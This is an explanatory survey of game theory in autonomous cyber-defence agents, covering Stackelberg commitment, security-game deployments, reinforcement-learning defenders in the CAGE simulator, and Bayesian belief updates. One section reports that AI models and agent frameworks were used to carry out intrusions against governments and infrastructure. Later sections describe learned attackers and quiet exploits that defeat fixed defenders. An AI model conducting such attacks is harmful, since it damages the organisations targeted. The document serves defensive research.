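# Game theory, attacker modelling and adaptive decisions in autonomous defence agents

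## An automated defender and an attacker who adapts

An autonomous defence agent is software that watches a computer system, judges whether an intruder has got in, chooses a response and carries it out, largely without human guidance. It might delete a file, cut a machine off from the network, restore it from a clean copy, or plant a fake password file for the intruder to find. Most security tools only raise an alarm and leave the response to people, whereas the introductory chapter *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023) describes the agent as "a doer, not merely a watcher". Research on such agents combines computer security with machine learning and game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes also depend on what others decide. It mostly concerns computer networks, though some of its methods come from physical security, where a defender might decide how many police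 officers to post at each airport. In simulators, the defender is called blue and the attacker red.

Game theory is useful here because an attacker, unlike a hardware fault, adapts to what the defender does. A company can count which disk models fail most and stock spares to match, and the disks will go on failing at the same rate. But an intruder who learns that the company checks its mail server every night at two will come at three, or attack the payroll server instead. Future attacks therefore depend partly on the defender's own rule. A log of past attacks records how attackers responded to the old rule, and it may be a poor guide to how they will respond to a new one. Adversarial reasoning means choosing an action by working out what an intelligent opponent wants, knows and will do in reply.

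### The NATO reference architecture

A NATO research group, IST-152, made the case for building this kind of reasoning into defensive software. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) reports on a workshop the group held in Prague in October 2017. The group published a first design in March 2018 and a much longer revision in September 2019, the *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018, revised 2019). Scientists from 11 countries took part, according to *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (2019). A reference architecture is a template that names the parts an agent needs and the information that passes between them, and leaves others to build the agent.

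The setting is a single military platform, such as a vehicle, ship or drone, with several computers on board. Enemy malware has entered, or may have entered, at least one of them. In an ordinary organisation, sensors would send data to a central room, where analysts decide what to do. Kott and colleagues argue that this arrangement fails on a battlefield. The enemy jams the radio, or the crew keeps radio silence to avoid detection. The crew has neither the skill nor the time to hunt malware, and a drone has no crew. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Pihelgas and Panico, 2018) adds that human operators cannot react fast enough even where they can reach the system.

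The group acknowledges that software with the power to delete other software may break the computer it protects. To limit this risk, destructive actions stay within rules of engagement and on the agent's own computer, and a human controller can watch and overrule the agent whenever communications allow. The group argues that the remaining risk has to be weighed against the death and destruction the enemy would cause if the agent did nothing. That argument depends heavily on the military setting. A bank doesn't face jammed radios or enemy fire that could justify the risk of a mistaken shutdown, so the case for autonomy in civilian networks rests mainly on speed and the shortage of skilled people.

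The architecture gives the agent five functions, and one of the report's scenarios illustrates them. Malware enters a vehicle through maintenance equipment and infects the computer that manages the vehicle's controls. From there it probes the internal network for the battle management system, which the crew uses to report status and receive tasks.

- *Sensing and world state identification* collects logs and network traffic and compares them with known patterns. The agent on the infected computer notices the unexpected scan and marks the machine as possibly compromised.
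- *Planning and action selection* works out what the agent could do and picks one course.
- *Action execution* carries out the plan, monitors its effects and adjusts it if they differ from what the agent expected.
- *Collaboration and negotiation* exchanges information with other agents or with a human. In the scenario, warnings from two subsystems lead the agent on the radio to refuse any change of settings made without special privileges, and the malware fails to hijack the channel.
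- *Learning* uses the results to improve the other four.

The opponent matters most in planning, which Kott and colleagues build from two functions. The first takes the current state and returns the feasible actions. The second takes a state and an action and returns the states that might follow, with probabilities if possible. Suppose the vehicle is in combat, a system file has changed and an unfamiliar radio transmission appears. The first function might return three options: do nothing, shut down one radio, or shut down the whole computer system. If the radio is shut down, the second might return a state in which a weapon malfunctions. Applying the two functions in turn produces a tree of possible futures, which the agent has to prune because it grows exponentially. Action selection then compares the futures with the mission's goals. When time is short, it takes one of the first plans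 available.

The second function is the difficult one. What malware does after the radio goes silent depends on what its author expected the defender to do, but estimating probabilities from earlier incidents assumes that the malware doesn't anticipate the defender. The group wanted an agent fit for a battle of "actions, reactions, and counteractions against a thinking, adaptive malware", but the architecture has no worked-out method for this. In an appendix, Martin Drašar proposes game theory as the formal basis for planning and action selection, but doubts that anyone can model an adversary's intentions and values realistically. Another appendix, by Paul Théron, asks for decision plasticity, the ability to change how the agent decides as well as what it decides. The report's closing roadmap allowed eight or nine years for the whole programme.

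### Attackers with agents of their own

Attackers have moved faster. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) dates the first publicly reported large-scale operation of this kind to 2025, when China-linked groups used Anthropic's language model Claude against foreign governments and critical infrastructure. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Many of these attacks rely on frameworks that developers wrote for authorised security testing and that attackers now combine with cheap open models. The operator of Artex, the most prominent framework, sets an objective and leaves the agents to find and exploit weaknesses, according to a Check Point Research analysis summarised in *How autonomous agents are being carrying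 out attacks* (Gibson, 2026). Another operation ran 44 agents against targets in Japan (The Hacker News, 2026, *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets*). The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness in these attacks. It found the frameworks noisy and so easy to detect, at least for now, but also quick, exhaustive and able to learn at once from a failed attempt. Active defence still made a difference in the spring. In a British government test cited by Csernatoni and Pawlak, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated intrusion but struggled against a hardened, actively defended environment. By early December the NCSC was reporting a further jump in AI's offensive capability, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

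Defenders cannot simply copy the method. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports two reasons given by Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture. An attacker's software can detect its own success, because the exploit works or the malware contacts its operator, whereas defensive work often has no clear state of success. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, while a bad defensive move, such as a firewall rule that blocks a business function, damages the live system it was meant to protect. Chismon concluded that agentic defence was not yet ready for organisations to rely on. The first problem also applies to machines that learn to defend, because somebody has to define success for them.

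### Two servers and one watcher

Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, treat attacker and defender as processes that adapt to each other, and propose game theory as the common framework for designing them. A small example introduces the vocabulary. A defender has two servers, the first worth 5 and the second worth 3, and can watch only one at a time. The attacker strikes one of them. An attack on the watched server fails and does no damage, but if the attacker strikes the other, the defender loses that server's full value. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice.

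Each side's payoffs are the numbers it receives for each combination of choices. In this example the attacker gains what the defender loses, so the game is zero-sum.

If there is no attacker and the servers simply break down one at a time, each fault hits the first server with some probability q. The defender's average loss is 3(1 − q) if it watches the first server, since it loses only when the second one fails, and 5q if it watches the second. The first loss is smaller whenever q is above 3/8. The defender estimates q from the maintenance records, picks the better server to watch and stays there, because varying the choice gains nothing.

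A defender that never changes which server it watches does badly against an attacker who adapts. If the defender always watches the first server, the attacker does best to strike the second every time, which causes a loss of 3. This is the attacker's best response, meaning the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. Always watching the second server is worse, because the best response to it causes a loss of 5.

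The way out is a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. Let the defender watch the first server with probability p. An attack on the first server then costs 5(1 − p) on average and an attack on the second costs 3p, and the attacker will pick whichever is larger. As p rises, the first quantity falls and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

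5(1 − p) = 3p, so 5 = 8p, and p = 5/8.

At equilibrium, the expected loss is 3 × 5/8 = 1.875 whichever server the attacker strikes. Watching each server half the time leaves the more valuable one too exposed, and the expected loss can reach 2.5. A strategy's exploitability is its expected loss against an opponent's best response minus the equilibrium loss, which here is 1.875.

| Defender's strategy | Loss if the first server is struck | Loss if the second is struck | Worst case | Exploitability |
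|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always watch the first | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.125 |
| Always watch the second | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3.125 |
| Watch each half the time | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| Watch the first 5/8 of the time | 1.875 | 1.875 | 1.875 | 0 |

If the attacker strikes the first server with probability q, the defender loses 3(1 − q) on average by watching the first and 5q by watching the second, as with the faults. A defender who can tell which loss is smaller will choose it, so the attacker does best by making them equal, which gives q = 3/8. The two sides' mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. When the defender watches the first server with probability 5/8 and the attacker strikes it with probability 3/8, the attacker gains 1.875 on average from striking either server, and the defender loses the same amount whichever server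 it watches.

The attacker strikes the less valuable server more often, five times out of eight, because the defender guards the other one more heavily. A defender who relies on attack counts will therefore draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose the log shows 40 attacks, 14 on the first server and 26 on the second, close to the expected split of 15 and 25. An analyst who treats the attacks like random faults and weighs them by server value will calculate an average loss of 1.95 from always watching the first server and 1.75 from always watching the second. The calculation is correct for those 40 attacks, but acting on it leaves the first server permanently unwatched, and the loss rises to 5 as soon as the attacker notices. Attack counts can also fall as a server becomes more valuable. If the first server's worth rose from 5 to 9, the defender should watch it three quarters of the time, and its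 share of attacks would fall from 3/8 to 1/4, which an analyst might mistake for a reason to guard it less.

The equilibrium strategy protects the defender but does not take advantage of a predictable attacker. If an attacker always strikes the second server, a defender who always watched that server would win every contest, while a defender at equilibrium still loses 1.875 on average. But a defender who leaves the equilibrium to exploit this habit becomes vulnerable to a cleverer attacker, or to the same attacker if it changes its behaviour.

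The attacker's gain also need not match the defender's loss. A thief may find little to sell on a server whose failure would halt the defender's business. When the payoffs do not cancel, the game is general-sum. Suppose the thief gains 2 from the first server and 6 from the second, while the defender's losses stay at 5 and 3. The thief is indifferent between the servers when 2(1 − p) = 6p, so in the Nash equilibrium the defender now watches the first server only a quarter of the time. The thief still strikes that server with probability 3/8, and the defender's expected loss is still 1.875. But the defender's mixture now depends on a belief about what the thief wants. If the intruder turns out to be a saboteur who wants to cause as much damage as possible, they will strike the first server and the expected loss will double to 3.75, which illustrates Drašar's worry about modelling the adversary.

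### Learning to defend in a simulator

Unlike the two-server game, which ends after one move, an intrusion lasts many steps. The defender sees only traces of it, and each response changes what both sides can do next. The defender's strategy is then a policy, a rule for choosing the next action from what the agent has observed. Writing out the full game and solving it algebraically is infeasible for most computer networks, so researchers usually train the agent by reinforcement learning, in which it learns a policy by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward r. Over many simulated episodes, training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Kott and colleagues sketch a simple version in which a neural network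 receives the agent's last two actions and what it observed after each. The neural network estimates the reward for each possible next action, in their example 0.07, 0.023 and 0.79, and the agent takes the third action because its estimate is the highest.

Reinforcement learning had already beaten expert human players at arcade games, and in an appendix Drašar considers whether the result would carry over to cyber defence, giving three reasons for doubt: there was no simulator to train on, a defender has many more possible actions than a joystick allows, and an attacker is a stronger opponent than the computer in a 1980s arcade game.

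The first gap closed soon afterwards, when CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, appeared in 2021 as a simulator for training attacking and defending agents. The Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership, built a series of public contests on it, the CAGE challenges. The first two concern a small company network and the third a network of drones, as *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) explains. The fourth has several defenders with limited communication and a shared reward, according to *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025). Researchers have used the second, CAGE 2, the most. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes its network, which has 13 hosts in three subnets. The attacker must work through the user machines and the enterprise servers to reach an operational server, and the defender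 observes 52 bits, four for each host. The defender can monitor traffic, analyse a host, set up a decoy service, remove an intruder who has not yet gained administrator rights, or restore a host to a clean state. Rewards are penalties only, so a perfect defence scores 0. According to *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the defender loses 0.1 per turn for each ordinary host on which the attacker has administrator access, 1 per turn for each such server, and 1 for every restoration. It loses 10 for a successful strike on the operational server, according to *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023). The attacker follows one of two scripts. B_line knows part of the network in advance and takes the shortest route to the operational server, while Meander scans each subnet and spreads gradually.

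The penalties provide the measure of success that Chismon found missing in real defence, but the challenge's designers simply set their values. Ignoring the chance that the intruder spreads, restoring a user machine improves the score only if the attacker would otherwise have held it for more than ten turns, whereas for a server the threshold is one turn. A policy trained on these penalties learns that trade-off, whether or not a real organisation would accept it. Critics also dispute what a good score proves, and *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) audits the latest challenge.

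Drašar's third doubt still applies now that the simulator exists. B_line and Meander do not adapt to the defender, so a policy trained against either of them is at most a best response to a fixed opponent, like that of the defender who read the log of 40 attacks and permanently moved the watch to the second server. Potteiger and colleagues added an attacker called RedSwitch. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) describes it as starting as Meander and switching to B_line after a random number of steps. RedSwitch exposes the defender to more varied attacks, but the timing of the switch does not depend on what the defender has done.

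## Committing to a randomised defence the attacker can observe

B_line and Meander ignore the defender, but a patient intruder studies the defence before moving. Much of a defence stays fixed long enough to study, such as firewall rules, patrol hours and the choice of machines that carry a sensor. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026) starts from this observation and models security as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender leads by fixing a strategy and the attacker follows by learning it and playing the best response. The game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who argued that a firm gains if it can commit to its output before a rival does.

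A defender can benefit from moving first and in full view of the attacker. The standard example comes from a 2006 paper by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm. The defender plays A or B, and the attacker plays C or D. Each cell gives the defender's payoff and then the attacker's.

| | Attacker plays C | Attacker plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Defender plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

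If both sides choose at once, A gives the defender a higher payoff than B whatever the attacker does. The attacker can work this out, so it plays C, which gives it 1 instead of 0, and the defender gets 2. If the defender instead commits to B where the attacker can see it, the attacker's best response becomes D, and the defender gets 3. Committing to the worse option helps the defender because it changes the attacker's reply.

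A mixture does better still. If the defender plays A with probability x, the attacker expects x from C and 1 − x from D, so it plays D as long as x is at most 1/2. Against D the defender earns 4x + 3(1 − x) = 3 + x, which grows with x, so its best choice is x = 1/2, for a payoff of 3.5. If x is just above 1/2, the attacker switches to C and the defender's payoff drops to about 1.5.

The commitment has to be binding, because once the attacker has settled on D, the defender would rather play A every time and collect 4. An attacker who suspects this will go back to C. Software has an advantage over people here because an operator can freeze an agent's policy, including its probabilities, and leave it running.

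At x = 1/2 the attacker is indifferent between C and D, and the 3.5 payoff assumes that it picks D. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) defines a strong Stackelberg equilibrium as one in which the leader's mixed strategy maximises its payoff, given that the follower plays a best response and breaks ties in the leader's favour. In the weak version, the follower breaks ties against the leader. The defender can usually get the favourable reply without relying on the tie-breaking rule, by changing its mixture slightly and giving up very little payoff. At x = 0.49, the attacker strictly prefers D and the defender still gets 3.49.

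When the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, commitment never gives the defender a lower payoff than a Nash equilibrium. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. If the defender commits to its mixture from a Nash equilibrium, every action the attacker uses in that equilibrium is a best response to that mixture. The attacker will pick the best response that suits the defender most, so the defender gets at least the average payoff over the attacker's equilibrium actions, which is the Nash equilibrium payoff.

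### One linear programme for each attack

Conitzer and Sandholm also showed how to compute the best commitment. The difficulty is that the attacker's reply depends on the mixture, and the reply in turn determines what the mixture is worth. Their method avoids the circle by guessing the reply. For each attacker action j, it looks for the mixture that pays the defender most among those mixtures to which j is a best response:

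maximise Σᵢ xᵢ Rᵢⱼ

subject to Σᵢ xᵢ Cᵢⱼ ≥ Σᵢ xᵢ Cᵢₖ for every other attacker action k, with every xᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ xᵢ = 1.

Here xᵢ is the probability of the defender's action i, and R and C are the defender's and attacker's payoffs. Both the objective and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. In the example, the programme for attacker action C requires x ≥ 1/2 and yields at most 2, while the programme for D requires x ≤ 1/2 and yields 3.5. The defender uses the mixture from the programme with the higher value. If no mixture makes an attacker action a best response, that action's programme has no solution and the defender ignores it.

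The method is fast in the size of the payoff table, but the table itself can be enormous. There are about 17 trillion ways to put ten guards on ten of a hundred targets. Security games shrink the problem by assuming that payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether a guard is there. The unknowns are then a hundred coverage probabilities, where c(t) is the chance that somebody is guarding target t, and they add up to at most ten. At each target both sides' expected payoffs are simple averages. For the defender it is

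c(t) × (payoff if guarded) + (1 − c(t)) × (payoff if unguarded),

and the attacker's has the same form. The defender solves one programme per target, each requiring that the attacker find no other target more attractive. Somebody then has to write rosters that produce these probabilities, which is easy when any guard can stand anywhere and harder when an air marshal who flies out also has to fly back.

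In the two-server game, the thief gains 2 from an unwatched first server and 6 from an unwatched second, and the defender loses 5 or 3 respectively. If the defender watches the first server with probability p, the thief expects 2(1 − p) from attacking it and 6p from attacking the second. The programme for an attack on the first server requires p ≤ 1/4 and gives a minimum loss of 3.75. The programme for the second requires p ≥ 1/4 and gives a minimum loss of 0.75, so the defender commits to p = 1/4. This is the same mixture as in the Nash equilibrium, but commitment reduces the defender's expected loss from 1.875 to 0.75.

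The difference comes from the thief's behaviour. When both sides choose at once, a thief who always attacked the second server would draw the guard there, so the thief has to spread the attacks. A thief who knows that the guarding probability will stay at one quarter attacks where the gain is greatest, which is also where the defender loses least. The saboteur wants only to cause damage, so that game is zero-sum. Lin and colleagues prove that the two equilibria then have the same payoffs, so the defender neither gains by committing nor loses by being observed.

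That holds only if the attacker learns the probabilities but not which server the defender will watch that night. A saboteur who can see which server is unwatched will strike that one, and the defender can then do no better than watch the first server every night and lose 3.

### Airports, flights and harbours

Police at Los Angeles International Airport were early users of the method. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues) describes ARMOR, a scheduling program that the airport police began using on trial in August 2007 to place vehicle checkpoints on the inbound roads, and in November 2007 to assign dog patrols to terminals. In the checkpoint model, the police choose a combination of roads to block. The attacker, who may be one of several types, observes the policy over time and picks a road or stays away. Payoffs depend on the chance of catching the attacker on that road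 and the damage an attack would do. Officers could override the schedule, and ARMOR warned them when their changes spoiled the randomisation, for instance by repeatedly forbidding a checkpoint that the solution gave a high probability.

Pita and colleagues compared their solver, DOBSS, which finds exact solutions, with two earlier algorithms. DOBSS is exponentially faster than one of them, the method of multiple linear programmes, when there are many attacker types, because it does not have to merge the types into one huge game. But the schedules are optimal only if the payoffs are right, and these results cannot show that ARMOR deterred anybody. Attacks on the airport were already rare, a plotter who gives up usually leaves no record of the reason, and no second airport ran the old schedule for comparison.

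The US Federal Air Marshal Service followed with IRIS, which schedules marshals on international flights. IRIS needed new solvers because there were too many possible schedules for earlier ones to handle. The service began a pilot in October 2009 after an extensive internal review. Reviewers can compare the schedules with the judgement of experienced staff and catch assignments that make no operational sense, but they can't test the schedules against real attackers. Attacks on airliners are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence that the schedule works.

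The US Coast Guard's PROTECT, in use in the port of Boston since April 2011, was the most extensively tested system. The first version of the model in *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) treated every target in the port as a separate stop. That required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets, and the Coast Guard thought it micromanaged the boat crews. The final version groups nearby targets into patrol areas and lists the routes that fit the time limit, with a choice of shorter or longer activities in each area. If an activity stops an attack on a target half the time, and the defender gains 150 from a foiled attack and loses 50 from a successful one, a patrol that includes the activity is worth 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × (−50) = 50 against an attack on that target. Hired risk analysts set the values from estimates of economic damage, injury and loss of life. For simplicity, An and colleagues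 assumed that the attacker gains whatever the Coast Guard loses. ARMOR and IRIS had avoided that assumption, partly because an attacker may welcome the publicity of a failed attack.

An and colleagues evaluated PROTECT by comparing its schedules with earlier ones drawn up by people, asking a team of mock attackers to assess the patrols before and after the change, and running simulations with errors in the payoffs, in what the attacker sees and in how crews carry out the plan. The U.S. Coast Guard reports that the old patrol patterns disappeared and that boats visited high-value sites more often. These are improvements in the patrols, but they don't show how terrorists respond. Mock attackers come closer to testing this because they look for openings as an enemy would, but they risk nothing by attacking, and deterrence depends on attackers weighing that risk.

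The same family of models has also been applied to fare inspection and wildlife patrols, where offences are common enough to count. Network intrusions are common too, so a cyber defender could in principle test deterrence in a way an airport cannot.

### Placing detectors against an attacker who plans

Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, apply the leader-follower game to computer networks. They model the network as an attack graph, whose nodes are vulnerabilities or compromised machines and whose arrows are the exploits that lead from one to another. All routes end at some critical asset. The defender places detectors on at most h nodes, then leaves and returns at random moments. The attacker is already somewhere inside and moves while the defender is away. The game is scored by the chance that the attacker reaches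 a target during a single absence.

The attacker plans by a Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing a sequence of actions whose results are partly random. Its state is the attacker's position and the number of arrows already crossed. Its actions are the arrows leading onwards. The randomness comes from the clock, because the defender may return before the next step. If the attacker makes λ steps per unit of time on average and the defender returns at rate δ, the chance of completing at least n steps is

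(λ / (λ + δ))ⁿ.

Kouam and Rass use λ = 2 and δ = 1, so each further step succeeds with probability 2/3. A two-step route works 44.4% of the time and a five-step route 13.2%. The value of any position is then

V(position) = maximum over arrows of [2/3 × V(next position)],

with V = 1 at a target and V = 0 at a node with a detector, where the attacker is certain to be caught. An attacker who knows the placement simply takes the shortest unguarded route.

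The defender doesn't know where the attacker is, so it chooses the placement that minimises the average of these values over all non-target nodes. Each node gets a variable equal to 1 if it has a detector and 0 otherwise. The values V are also unknowns, and the equations multiply them by these variables. A standard technique replaces each product with an extra variable and a few inequalities. The result is a mixed-integer linear programme, which is slower to solve than an ordinary linear programme, but standard software can still solve it for graphs of this size.

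Kouam and Rass tested the method on attack graphs of a robot arm, a mobile warehouse robot and Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application. They compared it with random placement and with a rule that guards the shortest route. The warehouse robot's graph has 16 nodes, one of which lies on many routes. With one detector, the shortest-route rule picks the same node as the optimal method. With five, the attacker succeeds 16.7% of the time against the rule and 2.5% against the optimal placement. Unguard has 33 nodes and four largely separate lines of attack, so blocking the shortest route sends the attacker down another. With five detectors, the attacker succeeds 27.5% of the time against the rule and 9% against the optimal placement.

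These percentages cover only one absence, so they understate the risk over several. If each absence gave the attacker an independent 9% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten absences would be 61%. The model also assumes that detectors never miss and that the defender learns nothing from earlier alerts.

Fixing the placement is a more questionable choice. Kouam and Rass exclude random placement because staff find it hard to carry out, although the airport police in Los Angeles managed it, and for software it is trivial. One of their own examples shows how much a fixed placement helps the attacker. An attacker can reach the target by either of two short routes, which succeed 80% of the time, or by a long one, which succeeds 35% of the time. The defender has a single detector. Wherever it goes, an attacker who sees it can take an unguarded short route and succeed 80% of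 the time. If the defender instead tosses a coin to choose between the two short routes and hides the result, each succeeds only 40% of the time. That is still better than the long route, so the attacker's best chance falls from 80% to 40%.

Hiding the draw also makes the attacker's planning harder. Lin and colleagues study sensors on the links of a network. When the attacker can see the sensors, finding the safest route is a shortest-path problem, which a computer solves almost instantly. When it knows only the probabilities, it has to account for sensors in different places switching on together. Suppose a route has two stages with a left and a right branch at each, and the defender flips a coin to put perfect sensors on both left branches or both right ones. Every branch is guarded half the time, so an attacker who treats the sensors as independent gives every route a 25% chance. But left-left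 and right-right each get through half the time, and the mixed routes never do. Lin and colleagues prove that finding the best route is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method stays fast on every large network. This gives the defender little protection in practice, since on networks small enough to check every route, their heuristic found the attacker's best route in 992 of 1,000 cases.

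### When the attacker misjudges, errs or wants something else

The theory assumes that the attacker knows the defender's probabilities exactly, and this assumption matters most when a commitment is close to a tie. In the thief example, if the defender watches the first server on 26% of nights, just above the tipping point of 25%, a perfectly informed thief strikes the second server and the defender loses 0.78 on average. A thief who instead watches for twenty nights and relies on the observed frequency has a 0.38 probability of seeing the guard at the first server on four nights or fewer. If that happens, the thief wrongly concludes that the first server is the better target and strikes it, and the defender loses 3.70 on average. The defender's overall average loss against this thief is 1.88, which cancels the whole benefit of commitment. Watching the first server on 40% of nights raises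 the average loss against a perfectly informed thief from 0.78 to 1.20, but lowers it against the thief who counts from 1.88 to 1.29.

A defence can be random without following a tuned mixed strategy. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI agent defending a practice network behaves differently on every run, so attackers cannot work out its responses in advance. Adding the agent reduced attackers' success across the scenarios tested. But its coverage also varied from run to run, and nothing in such an agent ensures that the most valuable machines get the most protection.

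Attackers also make mistakes or ignore small differences in payoff. Bulinski and colleagues show that if the attacker's payoffs are fixed and the defender's are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment either involves no randomising or is unstable, meaning the attacker has another reply that is equally good for itself but worse for the defender. Zero-sum games avoid this problem because replies that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. In the standard example, the defender gets 3.5 or 1.5 depending on which of the two tied replies the attacker chooses, and moving slightly off the tie barely helps. At x = 0.49, an attacker who plays C loses only 0.02 but lowers the defender's payoff by 2. Moving to x = 0.4 lowers the defender's payoff only to 3.4 and raises the attacker's loss from the same mistake to 0.2.

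PROTECT assumes an attacker who chooses better targets more often but not always. In An and colleagues' simulations, this assumption was more robust to error than assuming a perfect attacker. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) points out that the best commitment against such an attacker need not resemble the strong Stackelberg commitment.

Wrong payoffs do the most damage. Pita and colleagues present the standard example with one change, giving the attacker 2 instead of 1 when the defender plays B and the attacker plays D. The defender's best commitment is then to play A two thirds of the time, for a payoff of 3.67. If the attacker's true payoff is 1, it responds to that mixture with C and the defender gets 1.67, less than it would have got without committing. The Coast Guard could hire analysts to value its own losses, but they could not ask the attacker for its payoffs.

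### Frozen defenders and attackers who learn

A trained network defender with a fixed policy is a commitment, even if its designers don't think of it that way. An attacker can observe that policy by attacking the defender thousands of times in a simulator and learning from the results. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) does this to two strong CAGE 2 defenders: CardiffUni, whose approach won the contest, and KEEP, a later agent designed to cope with networks of different shapes. The score was the share of time steps on which the attacker disrupted the operational server. The attackers B_line and Meander scored 0 against both defenders.

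A learned attacker scored 0.66 against CardiffUni using only the actions the scripts already had. It was trained with rewards for each stage of an intrusion, such as gaining a foothold in the next subnet. A version trained on the contest's own reward scored just 0.03, and a tester who tried only that version would have called the defender safe.

KEEP held the learned attacker to a score of 0 when the attacker had only the original actions. Potteiger and colleagues then added a stealthy exploit, which the defender's monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%, and the attacker's score rose to 0.71. When the attacker could also flood machines with traffic, it scored 0.63.

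Retraining KEEP against the learned attackers recovered most of its lost performance. Against an attacker with both new abilities, KEEP's average score per episode improved from −894.1 to −39.7 and the attacker's success fell to 0. With the stealthy exploit alone, the attacker's success fell to 0.08. But the retrained defender faced the attacker it had trained against, along with the two scripts. Because the retrained defender was a new commitment, a proper test would require training another attacker from scratch against it.

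A study from quantum cryptography suggests that an attacker who can observe a defence may well find a way to exploit it. Two parties who exchange a secret key by the BB84 protocol watch the error rate of their signals, because eavesdropping raises it, and abandon the exchange if it passes a threshold, commonly 11%. In earlier work, that fixed threshold failed against an attacker that learned. *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) let the defender learn too, and neither side settled on a stable strategy. Each new attacker adapted to the consequences of the defender's latest response. The experiments cover only a simple defender that adjusts a threshold, and the extension to more capable defenders is argued but untested.

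*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) shows that repeated repair ends, with every possible attack covered, if the list of attacks is finite, the defender eventually blocks each one, and no update undoes an earlier fix. In a network, the list is unlikely to be finite and the fixes are unlikely to last, because new software brings new attacks and retraining a neural network can weaken what it already did well. When KEEP learned to handle the new attacker, its score against B_line fell from −14.9 to −21.2, although B_line still never reached its goal.

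## Deciding when the state of the network is hidden

Kouam and Rass assume perfect detectors, but a real defence agent sees only alerts, not the intrusion itself. An exploit may raise no alert, and an employee who keeps mistyping a password may raise several. The agent therefore works from a belief, a probability distribution over hidden facts such as which machines an intruder controls, and updates it as evidence arrives.

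Bayes' rule gives the revision. Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of being compromised. In any given minute its sensor raises an alert with probability 80% if it is compromised and 10% if it is not. If the belief before an alert is b, the belief after it is

0.8b / (0.8b + 0.1(1 − b)).

The numerator is the chance that the machine is compromised and the alert sounds, and the denominator is the total chance of an alert. The first alert raises the belief from 1% to 7%, the second to 39% and a third in a row to 84%. An agent that wiped the machine after one alert would wipe a clean machine more than nine times out of ten. The arithmetic is simpler in odds, because each alert multiplies them by 0.8/0.1 = 8, so 1 to 99 becomes 8 to 99, then 64 to 99, then 512 to 99. A minute without an alert multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The calculation assumes that the alerts are independent.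 If one faulty backup job caused all three, they count as one piece of evidence and the belief should stay at 7%.

The machine's state can also change between alerts, so the full update first predicts the new state and then weighs the observation:

b′(s′) = C × Z(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

Here b(s) is the old belief that the network is in state s, P is the probability that state s turns into s′ after the defender's action a, Z is the probability of observation o in the new state, and C is a constant that makes the beliefs add up to 1. If an intruder has a 1% chance of arriving each minute, the three alerts raise the belief that one is present to 7%, then 42%, then 86%.

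### When the attacker chooses how much noise to make

The 80% figure applies to one way of attacking, and the attacker can choose another. Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, measured the difference this makes on a testbed that emulates 31 components of an organisation's network and the clients who use it. Their novice attacker scanned ports and guessed passwords, and its alerts stood out clearly. Their expert used a quieter scan and exploits that need no guessing, and the alert counts during its intrusions mostly overlapped with those from ordinary traffic.

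Suppose a quiet technique triggers an alert 15% of the time. Each alert should then multiply the odds of compromise by only 1.5, and three in a row should raise a 1% belief to 3%. Silence misleads the defender even more. Suppose the defender thinks a machine has a 10% chance of being compromised, and five minutes pass without an alert. A defender who expects the loud attack will lower that estimate to about one in 17,000, but the correct figure against the quiet attacker is 7.7%.

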